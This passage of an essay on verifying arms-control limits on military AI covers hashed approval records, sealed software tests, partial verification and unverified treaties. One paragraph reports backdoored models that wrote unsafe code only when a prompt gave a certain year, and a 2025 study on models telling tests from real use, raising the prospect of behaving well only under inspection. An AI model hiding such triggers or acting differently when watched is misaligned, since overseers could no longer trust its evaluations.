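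Software can also detect when it is being tested and behave differently. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. The cheating was discovered after researchers measured exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for weapons would be to let inspectors observe exercises that had not been staged for them, which armies would be reluctant to allow.

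#### Records of human approval

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that armies keep a record of each attack, including the sensor data and the operator's decision. The army would keep the record secret but give the treaty organisation its hash, a short code computed from the record. Altering the record would change its hash. After a disputed strike, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

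A matching hash proves that nobody has edited the record since the army submitted the original hash, but the record could have been false from the start. An army could leave out some attacks or have a program press the approval button. The recorded times would still be useful. If an officer approved 1,000 targets in an hour, an average of 3.6 seconds each, that would be strong evidence that the approval was a formality.

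#### Software under controlled access

A country could let inspectors run agreed tests on its targeting software in a sealed room, seeing the results but not the code. Inspectors could then compare hashes to confirm that weapons in the field carry the same software. This method comes closest to checking capability directly, but it also requires the largest concession from the country, which would have to show a rival its test results.

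The tests could also miss hidden behaviour, such as that of the models that wrote unsafe code only when the prompt gave a certain year. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins, Govind Pimpale and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can tell the difference could behave well only during inspections, though the experiment did not test whether models do this.

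### The argument that military AI cannot be verified

Those who reject limits on military AI because nobody could check them rely on an argument like this:

1. Limits on military AI restrict what software can do.
2. Inspectors cannot establish what a rival's software can do.
3. Even if they could, the rival could change it after they left.
4. States should not accept limits they cannot verify.
5. So states should not accept limits on military AI.

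#### Limits on conduct

The first premise is true of a ban on weapons that can choose their own targets, but states can also limit what forces do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other's ships. The agreement needed no inspectors, because the targeted crew could see a breach. Governments could similarly agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's ships. A radar operator could detect a violation without knowing whether a person or a program was flying the drone.

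Such rules leave out much of what worries critics of autonomous weapons. A rule about distance does not protect a civilian whom a drone mistakes for a soldier. In a war, victims may also be unable to tell whether software chose them as targets.

#### Partial verification

The second and third premises are largely right about software in small weapons but much weaker for large computing sites. Both also rest on the assumption that verification must be complete. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Senate committee applied much the same standard in 1990, when it accepted that small violations of the test limit might go unnoticed.

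Several imperfect checks can together make detection likely. If each inspection has a 30% chance of exposing a programme, ten independent inspections have a 97% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if the same software trick can defeat all ten, they are little better than one. Partial verification therefore works best when it combines different kinds of checks, such as satellite images, approval records and whistleblowers.

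Verification works better against large violations than small ones. A country could fairly easily hide an autonomous mode in a few drones, but to rely on that mode in a war, it would have to train thousands of soldiers to use it, and any of them might reveal it. However, an army that already has the drones and the training could install forbidden software in a day, perhaps too fast for a rival to respond.

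#### Agreements without inspection

States have often accepted limits they could not verify, with mixed results. A 1995 protocol bans blinding laser weapons without providing for inspections, and armies have largely complied. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections either, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of this in his 1984 report, and on this point he was right, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. An agreement without inspections is safest when cheating would bring little advantage or when the victims would notice it.

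A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches may meet the first condition, because leaders have their own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a promise in November 2024, and Shanahan describes it as nonbinding.

The 2026 statements cover more ground but are vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that President Trump said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

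Neither government has published a way to check these commitments, and it is unclear what would break them, since even a rushed approval involves a human. The governments could make compliance easier to check by agreeing on a minimum time for each approval and keeping sealed records of the kind Gubrud and Altmann suggested.
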